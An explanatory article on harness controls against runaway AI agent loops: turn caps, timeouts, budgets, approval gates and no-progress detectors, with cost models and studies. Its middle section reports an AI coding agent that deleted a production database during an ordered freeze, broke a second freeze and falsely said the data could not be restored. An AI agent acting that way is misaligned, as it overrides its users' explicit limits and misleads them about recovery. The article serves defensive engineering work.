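# Iteration caps, timeouts and write-approval gates as controls on runaway agent loops

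## How an agent loop runs, and where a limit can be attached

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are functions that read a file, run a command, query a database, send an email or make a payment. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. A program around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input as text, and the model then produces its next output. This cycle is the agent loop, and the program that runs it is the harness.

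Most loops finish within minutes, but nothing in the basic design stops an agent from retrying a failing command all night or sending one customer the same message forty times. A runaway loop is one that keeps spending money or changing things without getting closer to completing its task. Developers contain it with limits in the surrounding software, such as a maximum number of rounds or a ceiling on cost, and with checks on actions, such as requiring a person's approval before a payment goes out. The concern here is error and accident, not agents that set out to defeat their limits.

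### The loop

In outline, the harness does the following. The comments mark who or what decides, at each step, whether the run goes on.

```
1   history = [instructions, tool definitions, task]   # a person starts the run
2   loop:
3       reply = model(history)                         # no decision yet
4       add reply to history
5       if reply contains no tool calls:               # the MODEL'S OUTPUT decides
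6           return reply                               # the run ends here
7       for each call in reply:
8           result = execute(call)                     # harness or service may refuse the call
9           add result, or error, to history
10      go back to line 3                              # automatic
```

OpenAI's *Running agents* lists these steps for the company's agent toolkit, along with one, omitted here, for handing the work to a second agent. The loop can exit only at lines 5 and 6, depending on what the model has just written. Anthropic says in the documentation for its Agent SDK (a library for building agents on its Claude models) that without limits the loop "runs until Claude finishes on its own". It considers this fine for well-defined tasks but warns that a request like "improve this codebase" can run long.

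An exit that depends on the model's reply does not guarantee that the loop will end. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not count it as a bound. The paper's scan of 6,549 agent projects confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 of them. Its leading example comes from Bisheng, an open-source project whose code calls the model again as long as the status field on the last reply reads "tool_calls" or is empty. Each web search the model requests adds two messages to the history, which goes into the next call. The loop will usually stop because models usually stop asking for searches, but the code has no cap on calls or timeout to force it to stop.

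Anthropic's documentation describes a normal run for the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". A turn is one model call plus any tool calls it requests. In the first turn, the model runs the tests, and three fail. In the second, it reads two files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix in a sentence of plain text with no tool call, so the run ends. A cap of two turns would have stopped this run before the edit, and a cap of three would have stopped it after the fix but before the report.

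(Usage varies, which matters to anyone copying a setting from one product to another. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describing OpenAI's coding agent Codex, uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer, and notes that one such turn could contain hundreds of tool calls.)

A failed tool call does not end the run either. In Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit, the error goes back to the model as a result so it can recover or try something else. Refusal works in much the same way. When a rule in Anthropic's SDK blocks a tool call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. This makes sense because most errors are worth a second attempt, but it means that blocking an action does not stop the loop. A harness can refuse every write while the agent keeps making requests indefinitely,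 and the operator still pays for them.

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Vaughan, 2026) gives figures on session length from production records of Codex's command-line version. Sessions had a median of 15 model calls and a mean of 40.6. Their median duration was 4.2 minutes and the mean was 62.6. The exact values deserve some caution because Vaughan's account is second-hand and covers a single coding product, but such large gaps between median and mean imply a small number of very long sessions.

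### Reads and writes

The damage a runaway loop can do depends on which tools it calls. A read, such as listing files or searching a database, returns information and changes nothing, so a loop stuck on reads wastes only time and money. A write changes something outside the model, such as a record, a file, a payment or a sent message, and someone may have to undo those changes after the loop stops. A developer can restore an edited file from an earlier version but can't unsend an email that a customer has read. Repeating a write can also add to the damage. Charging a card ten times takes ten payments, although setting a customer's address to the same value ten times has the same effect as setting it once.

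Software cannot always tell a read from a write. A tool that runs shell commands may list a directory or delete it, depending on the command. Anthropic's SDK always treats that tool as one that makes changes. It runs such tools one at a time, while read-only tools can run in parallel. For tools from outside suppliers, the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, provides labels that a supplier can use to mark a tool as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. By default, a tool without labels counts as a destructive write that is unsafe to repeat. The labels are only hints, and under the standard, client software should distrust them unless it already trusts the server that provides them. A limit on writes that relies on these labels is reliable only if the supplier labels its tools correctly.

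Irreversible writes seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls sampled from the company's public interface, and Claude classified 0.8% of them, about 8,000, as irreversible. The researchers could not inspect the underlying data for privacy reasons. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents edit files repeatedly and edits are easy to undo. The figure is some reason to think that strict checks on irreversible writes alone would interrupt few actions overall, but it is little guide to how often they would interrupt an agent whose whole job is to send email.

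### What a long loop costs

The cost of an agent loop grows faster than the number of turns, even if the loop makes no writes. In the basic design, the model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole history on every turn, including each earlier reply and tool result. Providers charge for this text by the token (a fragment of a word).

Suppose the first prompt has *s* tokens and each turn adds *k*. The first turn reads *s* tokens, the second *s + k*, the third *s + 2k*, and turn *n* reads *s + k(n − 1)*. Adding these up, *n* turns read

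*n·s + k·n(n − 1)/2*

input tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns and soon swamps the first. The table works this out for *s* = 5,000 and *k* = 2,000. The two cost columns use the prices for Claude Opus 5.5 in the price list of Anthropic, which imply $4 per million input tokens, and leave out the separate charge for output.

| Turns | Length of last prompt | Input tokens read in total | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
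|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43,000 | 480,000 | $1.92 | $0.30 |
| 50 | 103,000 | 2.7 million | $10.80 | $1.03 |
| 100 | 203,000 | 10.4 million | $41.60 | $3.05 |
| 200 | 403,000 | 40.8 million | $163.20 | $10.09 |

Ten times the turns, from 20 to 200, cost 85 times the tokens.

Caching, in the last column, means the provider stores its work on the unchanged part of the prompt and charges less for reading it again. On this model, a repeated token costs a twentieth of the normal price, and a token entering the cache costs a quarter more than normal. Bolin explains that with successful caching, computation grows in proportion to the length of the run instead of its square. But caching doesn't reduce the number of tokens in the prompts, and the provider still charges for each one, so the 200-turn run costs about 33 times as much as the 20-turn run even with perfect caching. Caching can also fail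 partway, for instance when a change to the list of available tools forces the provider to process the prompt again.

The formula overstates the total for very long runs because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history nears this limit, both Codex and Anthropic's SDK replace the older part with a shorter version, a process called compaction. If compaction cut the history to 20,000 tokens each time it was about to pass 200,000, the 200-turn run above would read about 20 million tokens, half the figure in the table. Once compaction begins, the total number of tokens read grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

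Without compaction, a runaway loop eventually fills the context window and fails with an error. Compaction removes this unintended limit, so a loop that would have crashed can keep running until someone notices the cost.

### Four places for a limit

A developer can attach a limit at four points between the model and the outside world, and different information is available at each.

The first place to attach a limit is the model's instructions. A developer can write "give up after three failed attempts" into the prompt, or have the provider insert a running count of what remains, as the feature described in Anthropic's *Task budgets* does for tokens. The advantage is that a model with the whole history in context may detect that five attempts at a login page have made no progress, or that the work is one step from done, which a counter cannot do. The drawback is that nothing enforces the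 limit. Anthropic calls its countdown "a soft hint, not a hard cap" and says that Claude may overrun it when interrupting an action would be more disruptive than completing it. Long runs also go through compaction, and the resulting summary may omit an instruction from early in the conversation.

Limits on the loop itself belong in the harness, because every reply and tool call passes through its code, the provider reports token use with each response, and the clock is available. A turn cap goes between lines 2 and 3 of the outline above, where Strands Agents checks its limits, and a check on writes goes just before line 8. Anthropic's SDK lets developers add such checks as hooks, small functions that run in the developer's own program, outside the text that the model reads. What happens inside a tool is mostly hidden from the harness. A single call to "run script" may send a thousand emails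 and still count as one call. Similarly, Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, covers only Codex's own shell tool, and tools from outside suppliers must enforce their own guardrails. A harness may also have no record of earlier runs. The counters in Strands Agents start from zero at each invocation, so a scheduler that restarts the agent whenever it reaches its cap effectively removes the cap.

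A gateway is a separate server between the harness and the tools that handles calls from many agents. Its operator can count calls across runs and notice, for example, that fifty agents have sent five hundred emails, even though each sent only ten. The operator can also change a rule for every agent at once. But the gateway normally doesn't receive the user's request, the model's reasoning or the amount spent on model calls. Calls can also bypass the gateway, for example when a shell command contacts the mail server directly.

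The gateway's operator also cannot group calls by task unless each harness labels them. Anthropic had a similar problem in its study of agent autonomy. As a model provider, it could observe tool calls from thousands of customers but could not reliably link separate requests into sessions, so it analysed each call in isolation. It also could not tell whether a person reviewed the action later.

The last place to attach a limit is the service that carries out the write, such as the database, payment processor or mail system. This service has the current facts, such as whether an invoice is already paid or whether an account still has permission to pay it, and a limit here applies to every caller, including one that bypassed the harness and the gateway. However, the service lacks the purpose of the write. Ten payments of $40 could be for ten orders or for one order paid ten times, and a payment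 processor can't tell which unless each request carries an identifier that distinguishes them. A limit at the payment processor also can't stop a loop that only reads files and calls the model, because that loop sends it no requests.

A limit on model spending fits best in the harness, where the token counts arrive. A limit on payments is hardest to bypass at the payment service, so a developer who needs both will probably have to set limits in both places.

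### The controls

An iteration cap ends the run after a fixed number of turns. A timeout ends a single call, or the whole run, after a fixed length of time. A budget ends the run once it has used a fixed amount of tokens or money. All three are hard stops, meaning that software outside the model enforces them regardless of the model's output, whereas a warning relies on the model or a person to stop the run.

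The remaining controls act on writes. A write cap limits the number, size or value of the writes in one task. An approval gate holds a write until a person or a separate policy check allows it. If the approval can't be completed because the approver is asleep or the policy server is down, a gate that fails closed refuses the write, while one that fails open allows it. Re-validation checks, just before the write, that the permission for it still holds and has not been revoked.

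These controls all assume that the agent's tool calls cannot reset the counter or open the approval gate.

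## The case for hard stops instead of warnings

Advocates of hard stops argue that it is unsafe to leave a runaway loop to a warning, whether the warning goes to the model or to a person. The model is the component that has already failed to stop, and a person reads messages far more slowly than an agent can make calls. On this view, only software outside the model can reliably end a runaway loop, by checking a count before each new call. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, writes that the control developers need is "a ceiling that halts, not a dashboard that reports". (His firm runs agents unattended for days at a time, so he has a practical interest in the question and perhaps a commercial one.)

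### Warning the model

A harness can warn a model only by adding text to its input, either as an instruction at the start of the run or as a message partway through, such as "you have tried this five times, stop now". If the model's next reply still contains a tool call, the harness executes the call as it would have without the warning.

The error from a failed tool call is already a warning. After thirty failures, the history contains thirty errors showing that the approach isn't working, and the model has responded to each with another attempt. A blunt instruction to stop may succeed where those errors did not, but it is added to the same history, and the model can still respond with another attempt.

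In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", which meant nobody should change live systems. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the instruction read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and that the agent deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

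Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts and his screenshots of the agent's output, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. He wrote that the agent had deleted data from the production (live) database and called this "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The agent said it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty, but this explanation deserves little weight because Lemkin asked for a reason and the model produced a plausible one. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that the agent also told Lemkin he couldn't restore the database, but the restore worked when he tried it.

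The freeze seems to have existed only as words in the conversation. Lemkin concluded that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in products of this type. The Register reports that he tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds of his posting that conclusion. He also said that he had given the agent an instruction eleven times in capital letters. That instruction seems to have been about inventing records, not about the deletion, but his remark still suggests that repeating an instruction did little.

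Replit changed its systems rather than relying on better instructions. It began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, which Masad said would prevent such deletions "categorically". It also improved its restore functions and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. An agent in development can't delete live data if it has no connection to that data, however badly it misinterprets an instruction.

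The Replit case is limited as evidence about runaway loops because the agent was not in one. A few database commands did the damage, and a cap of fifty turns or fifty dollars would probably not have prevented it. The case supports the narrower claim that a model may not follow an explicit and recent instruction in its input when it matters. "Give up after three failed attempts" is the same kind of instruction, so it could presumably fail in the same way. One incident with a mid-2025 product does not show how often this happens, and current models may well follow such instructions more reliably.

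### Warning a person

A person can look at the run from outside and shut it down, which the model failed to do, but may not do so fast enough. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. An accounting agent entered a runaway loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 high-cost API calls (requests to a paid online service) in less than an hour. The loop ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

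In Churchill's more detailed account of the trigger, a global financial-services provider had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in an accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a faulty entry in a field that should have been either empty or valid) and called a formatting tool to deal with it. The tool failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction. It also had direct read and write access to the company's billing databases, which would explain how a formatting problem could disturb real transactions.

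At 15,000 calls an hour, the agent made 250 calls a minute at about $3.33 each, or roughly $833 a minute. Suppose an alert goes out when charges reach *A* dollars, the loop spends *c* dollars a minute, and someone shuts it down *d* minutes after the alert. The total bill is then

*A + c·d*

A hard stop at *A* dollars removes the second term, except for the cost of any calls already under way. The table shows the result for a $1,000 threshold, which this loop would have crossed after about 72 seconds.

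| What ends the run | Calls made | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced budget of $1,000 | 300 | $1,000 |
| Alert at $1,000, action 1 minute later | 550 | $1,833 |
| Alert at $1,000, action 5 minutes later | 1,550 | $5,167 |
| Alert at $1,000, action 15 minutes later | 4,050 | $13,500 |
| Alert at $1,000, action 30 minutes later | 7,800 | $26,000 |
| No action within the hour | 15,000 | $50,000 |

If a person takes 15 minutes to act on the alert, the agent makes about 3,750 more calls in that time. Fifteen minutes doesn't seem slow for someone who has to notice a message and work out which agent is responsible and how to shut it down.

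Churchill goes further and claims that a run like this is over by the time a spending alert fires, which seems too strong. It would be true of an alert based on billing figures that arrive hours late, but software that counts calls as they happen could send one within two minutes. On the figures above, an alert with a 15-minute response would have saved $36,500 of the $50,000. The better objection to alerts is that the bill depends on how quickly one person reacts, which varies with the time of day and which no developer can configure.

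The case also can't show that an alert failed, because Help Net Security does not report whether the company had one or how the run ended. It is evidence about the speed of the loop. Vaughan's medians for Codex sessions suggest a pace of three or four calls a minute, and the ledger agent was about 70 times as fast. An agent that waits for each reply before making its next request could hardly manage four calls a second, so the ledger agent probably sent many in parallel or triggered many with each turn. If so, a cap on turns might have allowed far more calls than turns, and a cap on calls or dollars would have been safer.

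Warnings to people look much better at Codex's pace. A 15-minute delay would allow about 54 extra calls, costing less than $2 at the cached prices for a 100-turn run in the previous section. An alert is probably enough to limit costs when a developer is at the keyboard. It is weaker for a run that starts in the evening, since eight unattended hours at the same pace allow about 1,700 calls. Nobody can react fast enough to stop some writes. PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, lost its production database and backups to a single call, in an incident that took nine seconds according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

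An alert and a hard stop can use the same data. Mandiant's advice, as reported by Help Net Security, includes collecting data on agents' token use and their calls to other applications. A developer can send that data to a dashboard or compare it with a limit before each call. Churchill recommends comparing it with a limit. If the next billable call would cross the limit, the software refuses it, halts the agent and pages a person. Because the loop has already stopped when the page arrives, a slow response delays the task but doesn't add to the bill.

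### Loops without a stop

Most popular agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents, already offer a cap. The OpenAI Agents SDK has a maximum number of turns and raises an error when a run exceeds it. LangChain has a maximum number of iterations, and its documentation warns that disabling the limit may cause an infinite loop. Hou and colleagues built a program, IAL-Scan, to find agents in which no such limit takes effect. The 68 confirmed cases in the previous section came from IAL-Scan.

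IAL stands for infinite agentic loop, which the paper defines by three conditions. First, the program contains a feedback path, a route by which the output of a model, tool or agent leads back to another call. Second, that path repeatedly reaches something costly, such as a paid model call, or something that grows, such as the message history. Third, no effective bound limits the repetition. "Infinite" refers to what the code permits, so a program can meet the definition even if every run so far has ended after two turns.

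Such loops are hard to find by searching for loop statements, because the source code of an agent often contains none. A developer may register a tool in one file and leave the framework to call it from another. In LangGraph, a framework that represents an agent as a graph, the developer lists steps and the connections between them, and a loop arises when the connections happen to form a circle. IAL-Scan reconstructs these routes from the code without running it:

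1. It parses the Python files and records the parts that matter for repetition, including loops, retry handlers, calls to models and tools, additions to the history, exits and limits. Built-in descriptions of eight frameworks supply connections that the developer's own code leaves out, for instance which step follows which in LangGraph.
2. It joins these parts into a directed graph, in which an arrow from one part to another means that the first can lead to the second.
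3. It searches the graph for strongly connected components, which are groups of parts where a path leads from each member to every other. Any such group can repeat. IAL-Scan then discards the groups that an agent can't reach and the ones that look harmless, such as code that pages through a list of results.
4. For each remaining group, it identifies what decides whether the repetition continues and checks whether a limit covers that decision.

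In its fourth step, IAL-Scan separates an exit from a bound. In the Bisheng code from the previous section, it records the exit but finds no bound, because the model's output alone decides when the loop ends. Let *rₙ* be the *n*th reply, and suppose the loop continues as long as some condition *C(rₙ)* is true. If the model can produce a reply that satisfies *C* at every step, at least one sequence of replies keeps the loop running forever. If the loop also requires *n* to be less than *N* to continue, it ends by the *N*th reply for every possible sequence. The same reasoning applies to a loop that retries until a remote service recovers, since the service may not recover.

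An agent can also have a limit and still run indefinitely. For example, one may be capped at ten turns per run, but a larger program may rerun it every time an evaluator rejects its answer. If nothing limits the number of reruns, IAL-Scan treats the outer loop as unbounded.

Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 projects containing about 33 million lines of Python. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, then filtered out candidates that looked safe, leaving 74 reports. Two authors reviewed each report independently, agreed on 94.6% of them and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68 of the 74, a precision of 91.9%. In the six false alarms, a limit did cover the loop, but the program failed to recognise its form.

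| Failure pattern | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error, with no cap | 17 | 25.0% |
| Tool calls for as long as the model requests them | 16 | 23.5% |
| Conversation among several agents, with no cap on turns | 14 | 20.6% |
| Workflow that cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 13.2% |
| Messages that re-enter the program as new input | 7 | 10.3% |
| Delegation, evaluation and similar loops | 5 | 7.4% |

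Retries are the largest group, and the ledger agent's trouble also seems to have begun when a tool failed and the agent tried again. In one confirmed case, a project called LiteRAG, the program keeps asking a model for a plan until it gets one it can read that passes a check. When the program can't read a plan, it discards the error and asks again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

A case from NVIDIA bears more directly on warnings, because the loop itself contains one. The company publishes sample applications, and the code of its virtual assistant includes a loop that works roughly like this:

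```
loop forever:
    reply = model(history, tools)
    if reply has no tool call and no text:
        add "Respond with a real output." to history
    else:
        return reply
```

The developers added the extra message to handle blank replies. If a blank reply is a one-off, the message will probably fix it, though simply repeating the request might have worked too. But if the cause persists, such as a fault in the server that runs the model, the program keeps getting blank replies and adding the message. After a thousand blank replies, the history contains a thousand copies of the message, and each call costs more than the last. The fix is to replace the endless loop with a fixed number of attempts and return an error when they run out.

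These results support the case for hard stops less clearly than the precision figure suggests. IAL-Scan uses static analysis, which examines code without running it. The reviewers also confirmed the failures by reading code, and the paper describes no run in which one of these loops ran away. It classes 65 of the 68 failures as threats to the operator's bill, but that is a judgement about what could happen. The study is also limited to Python, eight frameworks and public code, and it deliberately excludes agents that have a working cap but make no progress before reaching it.

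The number of failures IAL-Scan missed is mostly unknown. Hou and colleagues partly checked this by running two other detectors on the 264 projects that had produced candidates. One was Codex, instructed to search the whole repository, and the other sent files to GPT-5.5 one at a time. Reviewers examined 239 places that only these detectors had flagged and found seven real failures. Nobody ran this check on the other 6,285 projects, so the seven are weak evidence about the total. Repeat runs of IAL-Scan on the 264 projects recovered 64 and 60 of the original 68, because the filtering model's choices varied between runs.

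The same comparison gives some idea of how well an ordinary review would do. Codex found 50 of the 68 failures, and the file-by-file method found 23. Codex had only three minutes per project and hit a time or error limit in 75 projects, so it might do better with more time. Still, a developer who asks a coding agent to look for missing limits should probably not treat a clean result as proof that none are missing.

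The 47 projects with confirmed failures are 0.7% of those in the study. The problem may be rare, but the figure partly reflects IAL-Scan's rule that a framework's default cap counts as a bound, even if the developer never thought about it. One of the six false alarms came from an agent protected by a default limit of three iterations. Some of the projects that passed may therefore be safe because a framework's maintainers put in a hard stop.

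### Why a helpful warning is not a guarantee

The case for hard stops is that a warning lowers the number of loops that run away but doesn't limit how far the remaining ones go. This argument is compatible with warnings having real advantages. The usual reply is that models have become good at heeding them, and a study of five models, discussed later in connection with withdrawn approvals, found that notices helped some of them. A warning also lets the model finish an edit or report its progress, whereas a hard stop may cut off good work.

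If each warning independently has probability *p* of ending a runaway loop, the share of loops still running after *m* warnings is *(1 − p)^m*. With *p* at 90%, three warnings leave one loop in a thousand running, which seems almost as good as a hard stop.

Independence is the doubtful part. The second warning goes to the same model with nearly the same history, so whatever made the first one fail is probably still present. Let *q* be the share of runaway loops in which the model will ignore every warning. The share still running is then

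*q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^m*

which never falls below *q*, however many warnings the harness sends. Take 10,000 runaway loops and keep *p* at 90%. If *q* is zero, three warnings leave 10 of them running. If *q* is 2%, they leave about 210, and a hundred further warnings would still leave 200. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured *q* for a current model. Lemkin's experience with the Replit agent, which broke a second freeze within days of the first, is at least a reason to doubt that it is always zero.

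Loops that continue after a warning have no upper limit on their cost, so a few of them can account for most of the total. Suppose a thousand runaway loops each stop after a warning at a cost of $5, but one more continues and runs up a $50,000 bill like the ledger agent's. That loop costs ten times as much as the other thousand combined, which total $5,000. An enforced budget of $20 per run would have stopped it at about $20 without affecting the others.

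Hard stops are also easier to test than warnings. A developer can measure how often a given model obeys a given warning, but the result may not carry over to the next version of the model, a longer history or a different task. A counter that blocks the 101st call does so with any model. The counter still needs testing, since Hou and colleagues found limits in the wrong place, but it is ordinary code, and a developer can test it with a fake model that always returns another tool call.

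Warnings are still worth keeping alongside a hard stop. A harness can tell the model at turn 80 that it has 20 turns left, stop the run at turn 100 and then notify a person. The warning gives the model time to save its work and describe what remains, and the run ends at turn 100 even if the model doesn't act on it.

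## The case against a fixed limit, and how limits are chosen

How well a fixed limit works depends on the number chosen. Critics of fixed limits can accept that something outside the model must be able to end a run, but they object that turns, minutes and dollars measure a run's resource use rather than its progress. A cap of 100 turns stops a database migration that is nine-tenths done as well as a run that has repeated a failing command 100 times.

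### What a fixed number gets wrong

Tasks of the same kind can need very different amounts of work, so any single limit will be too low for some and too high for others. In Vaughan's Codex figures, the median session made 15 model calls and the mean was 40.6, so the longer half of sessions must have averaged at least 66. A cap of 50 would probably cut off many of those long sessions. It would also let a session that gets stuck at its fifth call waste another 45.

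*Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) measures the first of these errors. Its agent answers questions by searching knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities such as people and places. The agent had a fixed limit of 10 to 50 tool calls per question and, when it reached the limit, had to answer with whatever it had found.

| Question set | Questions | Cut off at 10 calls | Cut off at 30 calls | Average turns once cut-offs were rare |
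|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 148 | 62 (42%) | 3 (2%) | about 11 |
| Extra large | 258 | 118 (46%) | 11 (4%) | about 13 |

The agent averaged 11 to 13 turns, but a cap of 10 calls cut off more than 40% of questions. Accuracy rose steeply up to 30 calls and then levelled off, so a developer who looked only at the average would have set the cap far too low.

A cap also tends to interrupt the hardest tasks. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about videos, some over an hour long, by calling tools that do things such as extract frames and read subtitles. It made few calls on spatial reasoning, its best question type, where it got 91% right. It made the most calls on types such as counting (60% right) and changes of state (42%). Some of those extra calls were no doubt wasted, but a cap based on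 the typical question would still mostly stop the agent on the questions that needed the most work.

The loss is worst when a run stops without saving any progress. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint on harness design, points out that the next run then starts from the same point with the same budget and no record of what the previous run found. A task that needs more than one run's budget can never finish, however many times someone restarts it. If a scheduler keeps restarting the task, the capped runs themselves form a runaway loop.

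These objections are strongest for long, open-ended jobs, such as a large coding task or the multi-day runs at Churchill's firm. For shorter tasks, a reasonable cap may rarely matter. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require web research. Raising the cap for an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30 calls per tool to 100 increased its average number of searches only from 13.8 to 14.2. The agent nearly always stopped by itself well before either limit.

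### Detecting a lack of progress

The most direct alternative is to end a run when it gets stuck, regardless of how many turns it has used. A simple detector works like this:

1. After each tool call, the harness computes a fingerprint (a short code derived from the text) of the tool's name, its arguments and the result.
2. It compares the fingerprint with the previous one and counts how many in a row are identical.
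3. If the count reaches some threshold, such as five, the harness stops the run.

A second version monitors the work instead of the calls. In *Bounded Loops*, the harness compares the agent's files before and after each attempt at the task and halts the run after a set number of consecutive attempts change nothing. If that number is *w* and the last change comes on attempt *j*, the run ends by attempt *j + w*. With *w* = 3 and a cap of 50 attempts, an agent that gets stuck after its fourth attempt stops after its seventh and doesn't run the other 43.

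Both versions can treat a waiting agent as stuck. An agent that has started a 20-minute software build may poll it, or check its status, every 30 seconds. It makes the same call and gets the same reply, "still running", about 40 times, and its files don't change. A detector with a threshold of five would end this healthy run after two minutes. One solution is a tool that the agent calls once and that returns when the build finishes or the tool's own timeout expires. The harness can also exempt known polling calls from the detector, but then it needs a separate limit on how long the agent may repeat each one.

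A cruder rule that checks only the tool's name would misfire much more often. Yang and colleagues instruct their agent not to call the same tool more than five times in a row. But after the agent searched a video's subtitles for an event, its next call was another such search 45% of the time, because it was working through the subtitles section by section. The arguments differ on each call, so a detector that compares them would not flag this agent.

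Detectors also miss real loops. Yang and colleagues describe stuck agents as repeating nearly the same calls, and changing one word of a search gives the call a new fingerprint. A detector will also miss an agent that alternates between two failing commands, unless it looks for repeated pairs. Developers can loosen the comparison, but this will flag more legitimate work. Checking for file changes can also miss a loop, because an agent that makes an edit and then reverses it changes something on every attempt.

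The detector can be broken without anyone noticing. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their harness contained six copies of the code that checks for changed files. Each compared the files with a snapshot that was taken at the start of the run and never updated. Once any attempt had written something, every later attempt also appeared to have made changes, so the rule could no longer stop an agent that had made early progress and then stalled.

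### Telling the model what remains

Another approach is to tell the model how much of its budget is left and let it plan. In Liu and colleagues' version, called Budget Tracker, the harness starts by adding brief advice on how to use tools when the budget is high, medium or low. After each tool result, it adds the number of calls used and remaining for each tool, and an instruction to make the best use of what is left. The table gives the BrowseComp results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

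| Countdown | Cap per tool | Correct | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| No | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0¢ |
| No | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| Yes | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

The paper emphasises that an agent with the countdown and a cap of 10 matched one with no countdown and a cap of 100, at 31% lower cost, but most of the saving comes from the lower cap. At the same cap of 10, the countdown made the agent more accurate but also more expensive, because the agent searched and read more. In this case the agent had been giving up early, and the countdown showed that it could continue.

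At a cap of 100, the countdown raised accuracy for all three models on all three sets of questions, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but gains in all nine cases would be unlikely if the countdown had no effect. The models date from 2025, and almost all the tasks were searches for an answer, so the result may not carry over to an agent that edits code or sends email.

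Better models don't seem to be reliably better at judging how much work they have left. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to predict, at each step, a range for how much more budget they would need and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Across four test environments, the correlation between an agent's ability at the tasks and its awareness of its budget was about 0.35, so differences in ability account for about an eighth of the variation in budget awareness (0.35 squared is 0.12). The paper also reports that training can improve this awareness, so the weakness may not last.

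A countdown from a generous allowance may encourage the model to use more than the task needs, and the instruction in Budget Tracker comes close to encouraging this. A small allowance could make the model rush or skip a check. Operators should probably word the message differently depending on whether they want cheaper runs or more thorough answers, and should measure the effect of the wording.

### Asking for an answer before the cut

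A harness can also make the cutoff less wasteful by reserving the last model call for an answer. Yang and colleagues' system has a default limit of 125 steps, which allows about 42 tool calls at the usual three steps each. When too few steps remain for another tool call, the harness turns off all the tools, so the model can only write text. Before that, it warns the model at 65%, 80% and 90% of the limit to stop double-checking, settle conflicting evidence by majority and commit to an answer.

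To test this, the researchers collected 217 questions on which an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro had run out of steps without answering. They then ran a different model, Kimi K2.6, on the same questions with four limits.

| Limit in steps | Approximate tool calls | Correct, of 217 | Accuracy (95% interval) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 91 | 41.9% (35.5–48.4) | 37,500 |
| 100 | 33 | 93 | 42.9% (36.4–49.3) | 37,800 |
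| 125 | 42 | 95 | 43.8% (37.3–50.2) | 42,000 |
| 150 | 50 | 93 | 42.9% (36.4–49.3) | 44,700 |

Every run produced an answer at every limit. The exact limit made almost no difference to accuracy, since the best and worst settings were four questions apart and their intervals overlap almost completely. Doubling the limit from 75 to 150 steps gained two correct answers and used 19% more tokens. For this kind of task, the objection that a fixed limit cuts off good work looks weak, at least for limits above about 25 calls.

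Yang and colleagues credit the forced answer with ending the unfinished runs, but the agents in all four tests also received the warnings. With the warnings off and a limit of 125 steps, 32 of the 217 runs gave no answer, 29 of them because they ran out of budget. A forced answer that worked on its own should have prevented those 29, so it seems that both measures were needed. Without the warnings, 76 answers were correct (35.0%), compared with 95 with them. This is better evidence for warnings than anything in the previous section, although the warnings were used with a hard limit, not in place of one.

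The 217 questions are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers selected them for causing loops. When they used Claude Opus 4.6 instead, they saw no unfinished runs on any of the five benchmarks the questions came from. How often an operator needs to force an answer evidently depends heavily on the model.

The main danger of forcing an answer is that a reader cannot easily tell whether the agent had finished its work or answered because the harness had taken away its tools. At 125 steps, 122 of the 217 answers were wrong. The benchmark also rewards guessing because its questions are multiple choice. Blind guesses on 32 questions with five options each would get about six right. An accountant who asks an agent to reconcile a ledger gets no such benefit and may well prefer no answer to a guess.

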